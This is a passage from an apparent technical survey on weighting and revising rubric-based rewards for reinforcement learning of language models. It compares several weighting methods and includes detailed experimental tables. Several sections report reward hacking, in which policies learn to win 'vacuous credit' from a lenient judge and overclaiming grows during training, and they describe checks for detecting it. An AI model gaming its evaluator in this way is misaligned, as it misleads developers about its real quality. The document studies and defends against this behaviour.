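| 0 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| 0.10 | 68.9 | 64.1 | 60.4 | 72.1 |
| 0.20 | 49.7 | 44.1 | 38.8 | 55.7 |
| 0.30 | 30.6 | 26.7 | 22.7 | 35.0 |

The variance rules lost more similarity than equal weights did. The decomposition predicts this, because errors add variance to the corrupted criteria and the rules then give those criteria more weight. RRT did best when errors affected only some criteria. It did slightly worse than equal weights when random errors affected all criteria, or when the judge was too lenient with longer answers. Such leniency makes many verdicts on the same answer wrong in the same direction, so it looks like higher quality.

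### When the criteria don't share one quality

RRT assumes that a better answer is more likely to satisfy every criterion, and that verdicts are otherwise independent. Yazdani and colleagues tested this with 48 answers per prompt and found that the fitted quality explained 73–85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. But this dependence was weak. The average correlation between two criteria was 0.04 on the medical data and at most 0.12 elsewhere, so most of what determines a verdict is specific to the criterion.

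Estimating discrimination also added little when predicting a left-out verdict from the others. Across all answers and criteria, the model gave a pass a higher probability than a failure 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when every discrimination was fixed at 1. This makes it doubtful that the network can reliably recognise noisy criteria from their text.

The assumption fails outright when criteria conflict, as safety and helpfulness can. Suppose answers with more specific medication advice satisfy most of a rubric's criteria but more often break its rule against giving doses without knowing the patient's history. Answers with higher estimated quality are then less likely to pass the safety rule. RRT allows only positive discriminations, so the best fit for the rule's discrimination is close to zero, as it would be for random verdicts. The rule would then have almost no effect on the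 reward, however large its hand-set weight. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for such rubrics. A simpler option is to apply RRT only to criteria that should improve together and enforce safety with a gate.

A milder problem arises when two criteria require nearly the same content. RRT counts their verdicts as separate evidence, so it overestimates how much information it has about the answer.

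### Credit for missing content

Some judge errors are both repeatable and consistent with the judge's other verdicts on the same answer. *MetaRubric* describes one kind, *vacuous credit*, in which a judge passes a criterion although the answer lacks the required content. In its example, a person with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the person lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still passes it on that criterion.

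To measure the problem, the researchers took 1,000 training answers that had received credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 removed everything that satisfied the criterion but left general statements. As a control, it removed general statements and left the required content. The table gives the share of answers that still received credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
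|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's answers lost the credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was removed than when general statements were. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but this is unlikely to explain most of the retained credit.

Random errors make a saturated criterion look contrastive. A judge can also make a contrastive criterion look saturated by giving vacuous credit, which means passing answers that only touch on the topic along with those that contain the required content. The policy then has no incentive to add the content. Grading the answers five times would not reveal the error, because the judge would repeat it.

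Giving the credit to only some of the incomplete answers can change which answers the update favours. Of the four headache answers in the section on hard requirements, Answer 2 gives the emergency advice and the right diagnosis but ignores the user's other medicines. If it also remarked that some medicines cause headaches, the judge might pass it on criterion B.

| Answer | Criteria truly met | Advantage, correct verdicts | Advantage, with vacuous credit |
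|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | +0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | A, C | −0.12 | +0.82 |
| 3 | A, B, C | +1.27 | +0.82 |
| 4 | A | −1.50 | −1.63 |

One wrong verdict reverses the sign of answer 2's advantage and makes it equal to the advantage of answer 3, which did consider the medicines. The update no longer favours answer 1.

A policy can learn to write responses that the judge wrongly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and examined the criteria that the judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint. The share of these credits that three frontier models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Across all their runs, about a third of the wrong credits were for content that was absent or only implied.

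### Requiring evidence for each credit

*MetaRubric* replaces the single verdict with three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage whether it contains the required information or action, and support whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The credit for criterion $k$ is the lowest of them:

$$\rho_k = \min\big(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}}\big).$$

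An answer that states the wrong sample size for a study passes on coverage but fails on satisfaction, while one that never mentions the sample size fails on coverage, even if the judge scores satisfaction generously. The rubric reward also can't exceed a score for how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and irrelevant or padded answers lose up to half of the reward.

The same judge gives all three scores, so one misreading can raise all of them. To check the judge, the method uses a small separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, which reads only the policy's answer and tries to answer multiple-choice questions about facts that answer should contain. Its accuracy is a second reward, weighted 0.3, compared with 1 for the rubric reward. The method omits this check on PubMedQA, a test of yes/no/maybe questions about medical abstracts.

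*MetaRubric* also pairs each training prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age. Each version has its own rubric, so a generic answer can't meet the requirements that depend on that fact. Between training stages, a language model proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must bring the judge's verdicts closer to reference judgments on a separate set of answers, and another review must confirm that the requirement has not changed.

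With Qwen3-4B, the complete method scored 78.4% on PubMedQA, compared with 72.4% for GRPO with an ordinary judge. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest conversations, the scores were 13.0% and 10.6%. Dr. GRPO with the ordinary judge scored 13.3% on those criteria, so changing the advantage formula helped about as much there as the complete method did.

Removing the evidence checks while keeping the multiple-choice reward and the paired prompts lowered the score by 1.2 points on HealthBench and 2.6 points on a dental imaging benchmark. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the evidence that the checks help is weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. Before training, a developer can repeat the deletion test with the three scores to see how much of the vacuous credit they remove for a particular judge.

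## Replacing criteria that no longer separate answers

Reweighting changes how much differences in criterion scores count, so it can't help when every answer gets the same scores. If all eight headache rollouts satisfied all four criteria, each would get full marks under any set of weights. The answers might still differ in ways a doctor would care about, such as whether they explain why the diagnosis fits the symptoms, but the rubric has no criterion for that. The developer can skip the prompt, sample more answers or write new criteria.

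### Skipping the prompt or sampling more answers

*DAPO* (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling* for mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. The trainer samples 16 answers to each problem, discards every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new problems until the batch is full. Tied groups have zero advantages even if the trainer keeps them, so the benefit comes from the groups that replace them. When the developers added dynamic sampling after four other changes to the recipe, a 32B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain at any step.

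In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of eight raised the training objective and used more compute but did not improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only worse ones. DAPO's published rule keeps or drops whole groups, so this test may have used a different filter.

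If a share $u$ of groups ties, filling the batch with untied groups takes $1/(1-u)$ times as much sampling, or 1.3 times at a tie rate of 24.5% and 1.8 times at 44%. With a rubric, the judge must also score the extra groups before the trainer can discard the tied ones.

Skipping prompts where every answer gets the same total score works well in mathematics, because a policy that always gets a problem right has little left to learn from it. But full marks on an open-ended prompt may only mean that the rubric is too short. Filtering by total score also keeps groups whose answers differ only on a minor criterion, such as the headache diary.

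*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes DAPO discard most very hard and very easy prompts, and adapts the amount of sampling to each prompt instead. This requires many samples when failures are rare. At a pass rate of 99%, it takes 100 answers on average to get the first failure, and if the policy never fails, more sampling can't help.

### Finding new criteria

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive new criteria from comparisons between answers. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works as follows at each training step:

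1. Sample eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. For each of eight pairs, have a language model list the differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turn them into weighted criteria.
3. Merge duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. Score the rollouts on the original and new criteria together, then update the policy.

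The list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so it doesn't grow during training. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on general prompts with human-written rubrics. All values in the table are percentages. The rubric score uses only the human-written criteria, and the last column gives the AlpacaEval win rate adjusted for answer length.

| Training rubric | Rubric score on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length |
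|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written criteria | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, starting model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

With the previous policy as the control, the new criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 points after adjusting for length. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers. On the human-written rubrics, comparing pairs of answers was at most 0.3 points better than reading single answers.

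Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the policy gradient is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a criterion lowers this bound only if the criterion belongs in the rubric, and a difference between two answers doesn't show which one is right. In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and two answers get full marks for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues count one answer's remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a strength missing from the rubric. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that remark would reward a false claim.

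Preference labels show which of two answers is better, so they can guide the choice of new criteria. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a language model compare a preferred answer with a rejected one. The model derives hard rules from explicit constraints, and principles from the less explicit qualities that distinguish the two answers. Their rubric-based reward model outperformed others of similar size by 8.4%. However, existing preference pairs may not contain the current faults of a policy in training.

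Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, look for criteria that separate excellent answers from merely good ones. Their argument starts from the policy that best balances reward against distance from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. If the starting model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of its answers receive 63% of the trained policy's probability. Ranking errors among these answers therefore do far more damage than errors among poor ones.

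One method collects answers from stronger models. In each round, it scores them with the current rubric, takes the two highest-scoring answers, and has GPT-4.1 refine the rubric to capture what distinguishes them. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with the resulting rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
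| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria, are better evidence.

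Criteria based on a stronger model's answers can include requirements that no rollout meets, so GRPO can't yet train the policy to meet them. Criteria based on differences between the policy's own rollouts avoid this problem, but they can't require anything that every rollout lacks.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Before training, a language model uses search results to write a permanent set of criteria for each prompt. At every training step, that model reads all the rollouts, including what their searches found, and adds criteria for strengths or faults that the existing ones miss. The added criteria count toward the reward immediately. After the update, the method removes those on which all the rollouts tied and keeps the ones whose scores have the largest standard deviations, up to a fixed number.

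Without the added criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. Added criteria can also catch unexpected faults. In a run on a single prompt asking for a survey paper, some answers contained Python code. The method added criteria against irrelevant code, which then became less common.

Like other variance rules, this one favours criteria with noisy verdicts. It also removes a criterion after a tie in just one group, even if the policy still sometimes fails that criterion, though the permanent criteria limit the harm.

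### Replacing only saturated criteria

RARE, the video-script method of Tian and colleagues described earlier, keeps every criterion that still separates the eight scripts for a request. To replace the saturated criteria, GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three replacements. Each replacement keeps the old criterion's maximum score. The judge then scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and these scores count in the current update.

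In one group, every script included the elements the user had requested, so the replacement criterion tested whether the plot explained them. A script that described its ghost as a fear of failure got no credit because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

The next table gives quality scores out of 100, averaged over three types of video and four training runs for each trained policy.

| Training reward | Score |
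|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| RARE, new criteria against flaws | 75.8 |
| RARE, new criteria for desired qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, both kinds | 74.6 |
| DR Tulu's rule, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| Fixed rubric shared by all requests | 72.8 |
| RARE, revised shared rubric | 73.9 |

Replacement criteria that penalise flaws made the eight scripts' scores differ again in 78.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for those that describe desired qualities. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and gave the quality scores, which could favour RARE. But when five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their source, they preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

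DR Tulu's rule helped in its original setting but did worse than a fixed rubric here. One possible reason is that its criteria for research reports can include facts from web searches, while script criteria have no such source. Another possible reason is that extra criteria reduce the weight of the original ones. RARE avoids this by keeping the number of criteria fixed.

Tian and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of one revision, with a second version of RARE that revises a rubric shared by all requests, using recent scripts from many of them. At the first revision for each type of video, they trained two branches from the same checkpoint for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric. Both branches had the same data order and optimizer state. The revised rubric's lead in test score grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20.

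The branches differ only in their rubrics, so comparing them gives better evidence that revision itself helps than comparing separate full runs does. But the comparison covers only three revisions of shared rubrics and doesn't test the request-specific replacements that produced the largest gain.

### Training the model that writes the rubrics

RACE, the method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, uses one model, Qwen3-8B, to write both the answers and the rubrics. When the answers in a group vary but receive nearly equal rewards, RACE leaves the group out of the policy update and stores its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It switches to training the model to write rubrics when the smoothed share of groups with high, nearly equal rewards reaches a threshold, initially 40%.

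For each stored pair, the model then writes eight rubrics. If $m$ is the gap between the two answers' scores under a new rubric and $m_{\text{old}}$ the gap under the old one, the new rubric earns

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

RACE returns to training the policy when the average rubric reward stops improving.

RACE stores a pair of answers when the old rubric hardly separates their group, yet it uses that same rubric to decide which answer is better. If the two scores tie exactly, a fixed rule breaks the tie, and the model learns to separate the answers in an arbitrary direction. The paper reports that the two answers' scores under the old rubric differed by less than 0.025 in 5.2% of cases, which is surprisingly few given how many policy groups tied. No outside source, such as preference labels, corrects the order.

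After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, which alternates between policy and rubric training every 50 steps. RACE with a fixed alternation also scored 71.3, which suggests that the timing matters. But shortening RACE's target phases from 25 and 12 steps to 10 and 5 lowered its average almost as much, to 71.4. The advantage therefore depends on these settings, and the paper reports their effects only on the same eight benchmarks.

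Changing the criteria also adds far more model calls in RACE than in RARE. RACE needs 512 judge calls for a policy update and 1,024 for a rubric update, so its 200 rubric updates added 80% to the judge calls of its 500 policy updates, although each call went to a small model. RARE's replacements for individual requests raised the total number of judge and generator calls by only 7.8%, from 85,504 to 92,176.

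### Criteria that separate answers for the wrong reason

A search for criteria that separate answers can drift from the purpose of the task. *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with expert reference answers. It values a criterion by how much higher the reference scores on it than the policy's answers do, minus a penalty for unstable verdicts. A criterion that the reference fails and the policy's answers pass gets a negative value. *SibylSense* stores the highest-valued criteria in a memory that guides rubric writing for new prompts, which have no reference answer.

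Using a reference answer doesn't rule out trivial criteria. With a fixed pool of answers to medical questions, the highest-valued criteria in the memory included writing a single paragraph without Markdown formatting. Such criteria reached the maximum value of 1.0, presumably because the references were plain text and the policy's answers weren't.

Xu and colleagues then trained the policy on these rubrics, collected new answers from it and searched for criteria again. The new answers were harder to tell from the references, and the search added a clinical reasoning criterion for contrasting the recommended treatment with the alternatives. Its value was 0.583, so it separated the answers less sharply than formatting had.

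On medical questions, policies trained with the refreshed memory won 60.6% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 56.0% without the refresh and 49.6% with the dataset's original rubrics. On summaries of government reports, the refresh raised the win rate only from 52.6% to 52.9%. The evaluation judge used reference answers as its standard, so it may also have favored answers that resembled them in style.

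A trivial replacement criterion does more harm if it takes over a large weight. In the headache rubric, the only saturated criterion is the emergency advice, which has a weight of 5. Suppose its replacement rewards bullet points at the same weight, and four of the eight answers use them. If the criteria are independent, bullet points then account for 65% of the reward variance, and the share from the correct diagnosis falls from 67% to 23%.

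A new criterion should therefore get its own weight, but only after passing the editing test described for overlapping criteria. If an expert has no preference between a passing answer and a copy edited to fail only the new criterion, the criterion doesn't belong in the reward.

### Rewards that no longer compare

Replacing criteria also changes what a reward means. With the bullet-point criterion, the mean reward of the eight headache answers falls from 0.77 to 0.56, although the answers are the same. GRPO still works because it compares answers scored with the same rubric. But a plot of the training reward no longer shows whether the policy is improving, so the developer can't use it to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop. A higher training reward is also not good evidence that one run beat another. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards did not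 always do best on their benchmarks.

When a rubric is revised, scoring the same answers with both versions shows how much the revision itself changed the reward. Any later change under the new rubric is due to the policy. RARE makes this comparison before it accepts a revised shared rubric, and rejects the revision if the mean reward moves by more than 0.35.

### Keeping retired criteria under watch

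A policy can get worse on a criterion after it is removed from the reward, but Tian and colleagues' tests of replaced criteria, described earlier, couldn't distinguish such declines from sampling error. Scoring the fixed-rubric run's answers on the same criteria would have provided a baseline.

Safety requirements should never retire. Under standard GRPO, keeping them costs only the judge's time. For other criteria, a workable rule has four parts:

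1. Retire a criterion only after 60 answers in a row have passed it, which rules out a failure rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence.
2. Every 50 training steps, score 60 new answers on the retired criteria.
3. Confirm each failure with a more accurate judge or a person. A judge that makes errors on 10% of verdicts would report about six failures in 60 even if every answer passed.
4. After four confirmed failures in one check, restore the criterion at its original weight, next to any replacement.

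If the policy has started to fail the criterion 10% of the time, one check has an 86% chance of detecting this. At a failure rate of 2%, the check restores the criterion only 3% of the time. With 32 prompts and eight rollouts per step, the 60 extra answers increase the number of sampled answers by about 0.5%.

A criterion written for one prompt is rarely used to grade as many as 60 answers. The developer can pool similar criteria from many prompts, such as all those that require an answer to consider the user's other medicines, and retire or restore them together. Pooling may hide a lapse on a single prompt, so a criterion that matters for only one prompt is better left in its rubric.

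## Checking whether a weighting improved the model

Changing the weights, like replacing criteria, means that training rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. Six checks help to show whether the answers have improved.

### Score every run with fixed weights

The eight headache rollouts earn a mean reward of 0.77 with the clinician's weights. The same answers earn 0.70 with POW3R's weights, 0.50 with the simplest form of DIVA and 0.32 with CompoWorld's weights. If a developer switched weighting rules during a run, the reward would jump even if the answers stayed the same.

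The reward can also rise while an important criterion gets worse. Suppose that after another 100 steps, the number of answers that suggest a diary rises from one to seven out of eight, but the number that name the correct diagnosis falls from four to two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, CompoWorld's weights | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Mean reward, clinician's weights | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Answers with both emergency advice and the diagnosis | 50% | 25% |

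CompoWorld's rule recomputes the weights from the new answers, and the reward rises by almost a third. The clinician's weights show no improvement.

To catch this mistake, the developer can choose one set of weights before training and score every run with it. This set should differ from the training weights, because a run has an advantage when it is scored with the weights it trained on. Scoring with a second fixed set, such as equal weights, shows whether the ranking of two runs depends on the choice of weights.

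### Use a second judge

Fixed weights don't help if the judge's verdicts are wrong. A more accurate judge from another model family can grade a sample of the same answers on the same rubric to detect whether the policy has learned to exploit the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per domain, using three frontier models as judges.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training judge's score rose almost to the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, HealthBench scores improved up to the last checkpoint. The three models still rejected 15–21% of the newly credited medical criteria, but that share didn't grow.

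The trend matters more than the size of the gap between two judges' scores. If one judge is always stricter, its scores are lower throughout, but constant strictness can't make them fall while the other judge's scores rise.

A second judge with the same rubric can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. To find them, Mahmoud and colleagues also had judges compare answers without the rubric. On the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Reweighting can fix such a problem only if the rubric already contains criteria against false claims and padding.

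These comparisons are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model score.

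A developer can test the checks by giving the training judge a known bias and seeing whether the checks detect the policy exploiting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed for such experiments.

### Report how many answers meet every requirement

The mean score can hide compensation, even with fixed weights and an accurate judge. In the headache example, the clinician's score stays at 0.77 while the share of answers with both essentials halves. Tyagi and colleagues use the term *strict completion* for the share of prompts whose answer meets every required criterion.

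Strict completion works best with a short list of required criteria, because few answers meet a long list in full. It also needs many test prompts. If 20% of answers meet every required criterion, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

### Plot each criterion over time

The developer can plot each criterion's pass rate, preferably from the second judge's verdicts, to spot a drop on one criterion that gains on other criteria have hidden. Criteria written for single prompts have too few verdicts to plot individually, so the developer can group them by type.

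Mahmoud and colleagues separated criteria that reward including something from criteria that reward avoiding a fault. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The total score still rose because the first group had 90.2% of the weight.

Reading a few answers next to their criterion scores also helps. Huang and colleagues describe a prompt whose rubric requires a first-person profile. The model trained with static weights wrote "He moved..." and scored 2 out of 10 on that criterion, while its scores on the other five were close to saturated.

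### Compare runs at equal compute

If a developer compares runs by training steps, a gain from extra computation can look like a gain from better weighting, because one method may sample more answers per step or call the judge more often. The developer should count generated tokens, judge calls and total time, and give the baseline as many tuning runs as the new method.

Similar scores can also hide side effects, such as longer answers. With Qwen3.5-2B, Yazdani and colleagues found almost no difference in score between RRT and the ordinary weighted sum, but typical answer length grew by 134% with the weighted sum and by only 22% with RRT.

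A policy that learns slowly may exploit the judge less at step 600 only because it has learned less by then. Reporting both the best checkpoint and the average over a late period helps distinguish a better policy from one that merely declines more slowly. The developer should choose the best checkpoint using validation prompts, because choosing it using the test prompts inflates the result.

### Repeat the runs

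Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores, so when each weighting is trained only once, a difference in scores can come from the random seed rather than the weighting. Confidence intervals calculated over test prompts don't include this variation between runs, because they treat each trained model as fixed.

The two-run comparison in *CompoWorld*, described earlier, has this weakness. Several runs of both the baseline and the new method would show whether the gap between them is unusual.

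### Hiding part of the rubric

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues applied several of these checks to *Rubric Dropout*, a method that hides a random part of the rubric at each training step. The policy can't count on being rewarded for the same shortcut every time. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a share $f$ of the criteria to drop at random, but always keep at least three.
2. Score all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria.
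3. Choose again at the next step.
4. Evaluate the policy on the full rubric.

The judge still reads every criterion in one call, so dropout adds no judging cost.

On average, dropout only scales down the gaps between rewards, which GRPO's standardisation mostly cancels. It also adds noise. If each criterion drops out independently, the variance of rollout $i$'s weighted score relative to the group mean, before standardisation, is

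$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,(b_{ij}-p_j)^2,$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the verdict and $p_j$ the pass rate. Suppose one rollout owes its lead to a single criterion of weight 6 and another owes an equal lead to six criteria of weight 1, all with the same pass rate. The noise is about 2.4 times as large for the first. Dropout may therefore slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though Yang and colleagues treat this as a motivation, not an established mechanism.

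They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate test prompts with different rubrics. The main signs of reward hacking were a growing gap between the two judges' scores and *overclaiming*, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected. The table gives averages over steps 400–600, in percent.

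| Model and domain | Stronger judge's score: no dropout | About 30% | About 50% | Overclaiming: no dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
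| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 44.1 |

The training reward would not have shown these differences. Seven 8B medical runs had average rewards between 97.3% and 98.0% late in training, and the run without dropout had the highest.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8B model fell 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping early would have helped much more. The best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with 50% dropout. A developer who can run periodic checks with a stronger judge should therefore use them to choose when to stop, whether or not training uses dropout.

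Yang and colleagues also tested *block dropout*, which drops similarly worded criteria together. Independent 50% dropout removes both copies of a duplicated criterion only a quarter of the time, so a remaining copy often keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across the six combinations of model and domain.

For the 4B medical model, they ran each kind of dropout twice. Independent dropout scored 26.2% and then 23.1%, and block dropout scored 25.1% and then 25.9%. The table above uses the 26.2% run, which is 3.0 points better than no dropout. The other independent run is 0.1 points worse than no dropout. The 2.8-point advantage for block dropout comes from comparing the later runs. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

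The two pairs together suggest a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between identical runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, but with this much variation, most of the medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance. The 8B science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are much stronger evidence. If the estimate is right, reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about five runs per method.

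### What dropout implies for concentrated weights

In another 8B medical run, Yang and colleagues replaced dropout with POW3R. The run's late score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary weighted sum, and its overclaiming was 42.2%, the highest of the seven runs. They suggest that weighting by variance puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. This fits the earlier finding that judge errors create variance, which leads variance rules to give the affected criteria extra weight.

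The 1.2-point loss could easily be due to chance. The implementation also differed from the original POW3R. The rubrics had no categories to balance, and the code computed each factor from the current group without smoothing.

POW3R concentrates weight only mildly, because its limits of 0.67 and 1.5 let the ratio between two criteria's weights change by at most a factor of 2.2. CompoWorld and Focal Reward can concentrate weight much more, as they did in the headache rubric. If concentrated weights do encourage exploitation, these two rules are riskier than POW3R, but the dropout experiments didn't include them. A developer who uses such a rule should check it often with a second judge and limit how much weight one criterion can gain.

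Dropout also has a risk, because at a 50% rate an answer that omits the emergency advice would go unpenalised for the omission in about half of the steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they haven't tested this.

### DIVA, POW3R and Rubric Response Theory on the same data

Yazdani and colleagues compared the three methods by training Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets with GPT-5.5 as the judge. They used validation prompts to choose checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of available points earned on held-out prompts, calculated with the hand-set weights.

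| Reward | Science | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| Weighted sum | 77.8 | 73.8 |
| DIVA | 78.3 | 73.1 |
| POW3R | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| RRT | 79.4 | 75.5 |

RRT also led POW3R by 0.8 points when every criterion counted equally, so its lead doesn't depend on the hand-set weights.

Each result comes from one training run per dataset. If runs vary here as much as in the dropout experiments, and independently across datasets, the difference between two four-dataset averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points. RRT's lead over the weighted sum would then be 1.5 standard errors, and its lead over POW3R only 0.7. The noise may be smaller than this, because the estimate comes from late in training, when policies were getting worse. But RRT had no clear advantage over the weighted sum with the two other base models, so these results aren't enough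 to rank the methods reliably.

As in the original experiments, POW3R's reweighting may have started too late to explain its result. Three of the datasets have 5,000 training prompts each, so at 32 prompts per step, POW3R's factors first change after about 156 steps. The chosen checkpoints for the weighted sum and RRT on these datasets all came from step 150 or earlier. If POW3R's did too, reweighting had not yet begun, and its gains on these datasets must come from category balancing or chance.

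POW3R's largest gain over the weighted sum was 2.8 points on medical prompts from RubricHub, the same collection on which Yang and colleagues found a 1.2-point loss. POW3R's stronger training judge could explain the difference, since a variance rule amplifies judging errors and a more accurate judge makes fewer of them. So could the different tests: Yazdani and colleagues tested POW3R on held-out prompts from the training collection, while Yang and colleagues used HealthBench's hardest conversations. The results come from single runs, so chance could explain the difference equally well.

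A gain of one or two points is enough to justify trying a method, but not to conclude that it works better. The evidence is stronger when the gain recurs in separate runs and also appears under a second judge.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward jumps when the weights or criteria change | The reward now measures something different | Rescore saved answers with fixed weights and the original rubric |
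| The reward spread widens but learning doesn't speed up | GRPO's standardisation cancels the wider spread | Check whether the weights of contrastive criteria changed relative to one another |
| Most groups tie | The rubric is saturated, or the answers are nearly identical | Add criteria if the answers differ; otherwise restore variety in sampling |
| A criterion stays at 0% | The policy can't meet it, or the wording or judge prevents a pass | Edit an answer to meet it and judge it again |
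| The same answer gets different verdicts | The judge is unreliable on that criterion | Reword the criterion, average several verdicts or use a better judge |
| The training judge's score rises while a second judge's falls | The policy is exploiting judge errors | Return to the second judge's best checkpoint and improve the training judge |
| Scores rise under both judges, but readers without the rubric prefer older answers | The rubric omits faults such as padding or false claims | Add criteria against those faults |
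| The mean score rises but fewer answers meet every requirement | Easy criteria make up for missed essentials | Use a gate or groups of criteria that must all hold |
| A criterion that used to pass starts to fail | Reweighting or removal weakened its signal | Restore its original weight and keep monitoring it |
| A criterion's weight and pass rate swing up and down together | The weights change too fast, or two criteria conflict | Make smaller adjustments or fix the balance between them |
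| The gain disappears in a repeat run | The first result was partly luck | Run both methods several times and report every result |
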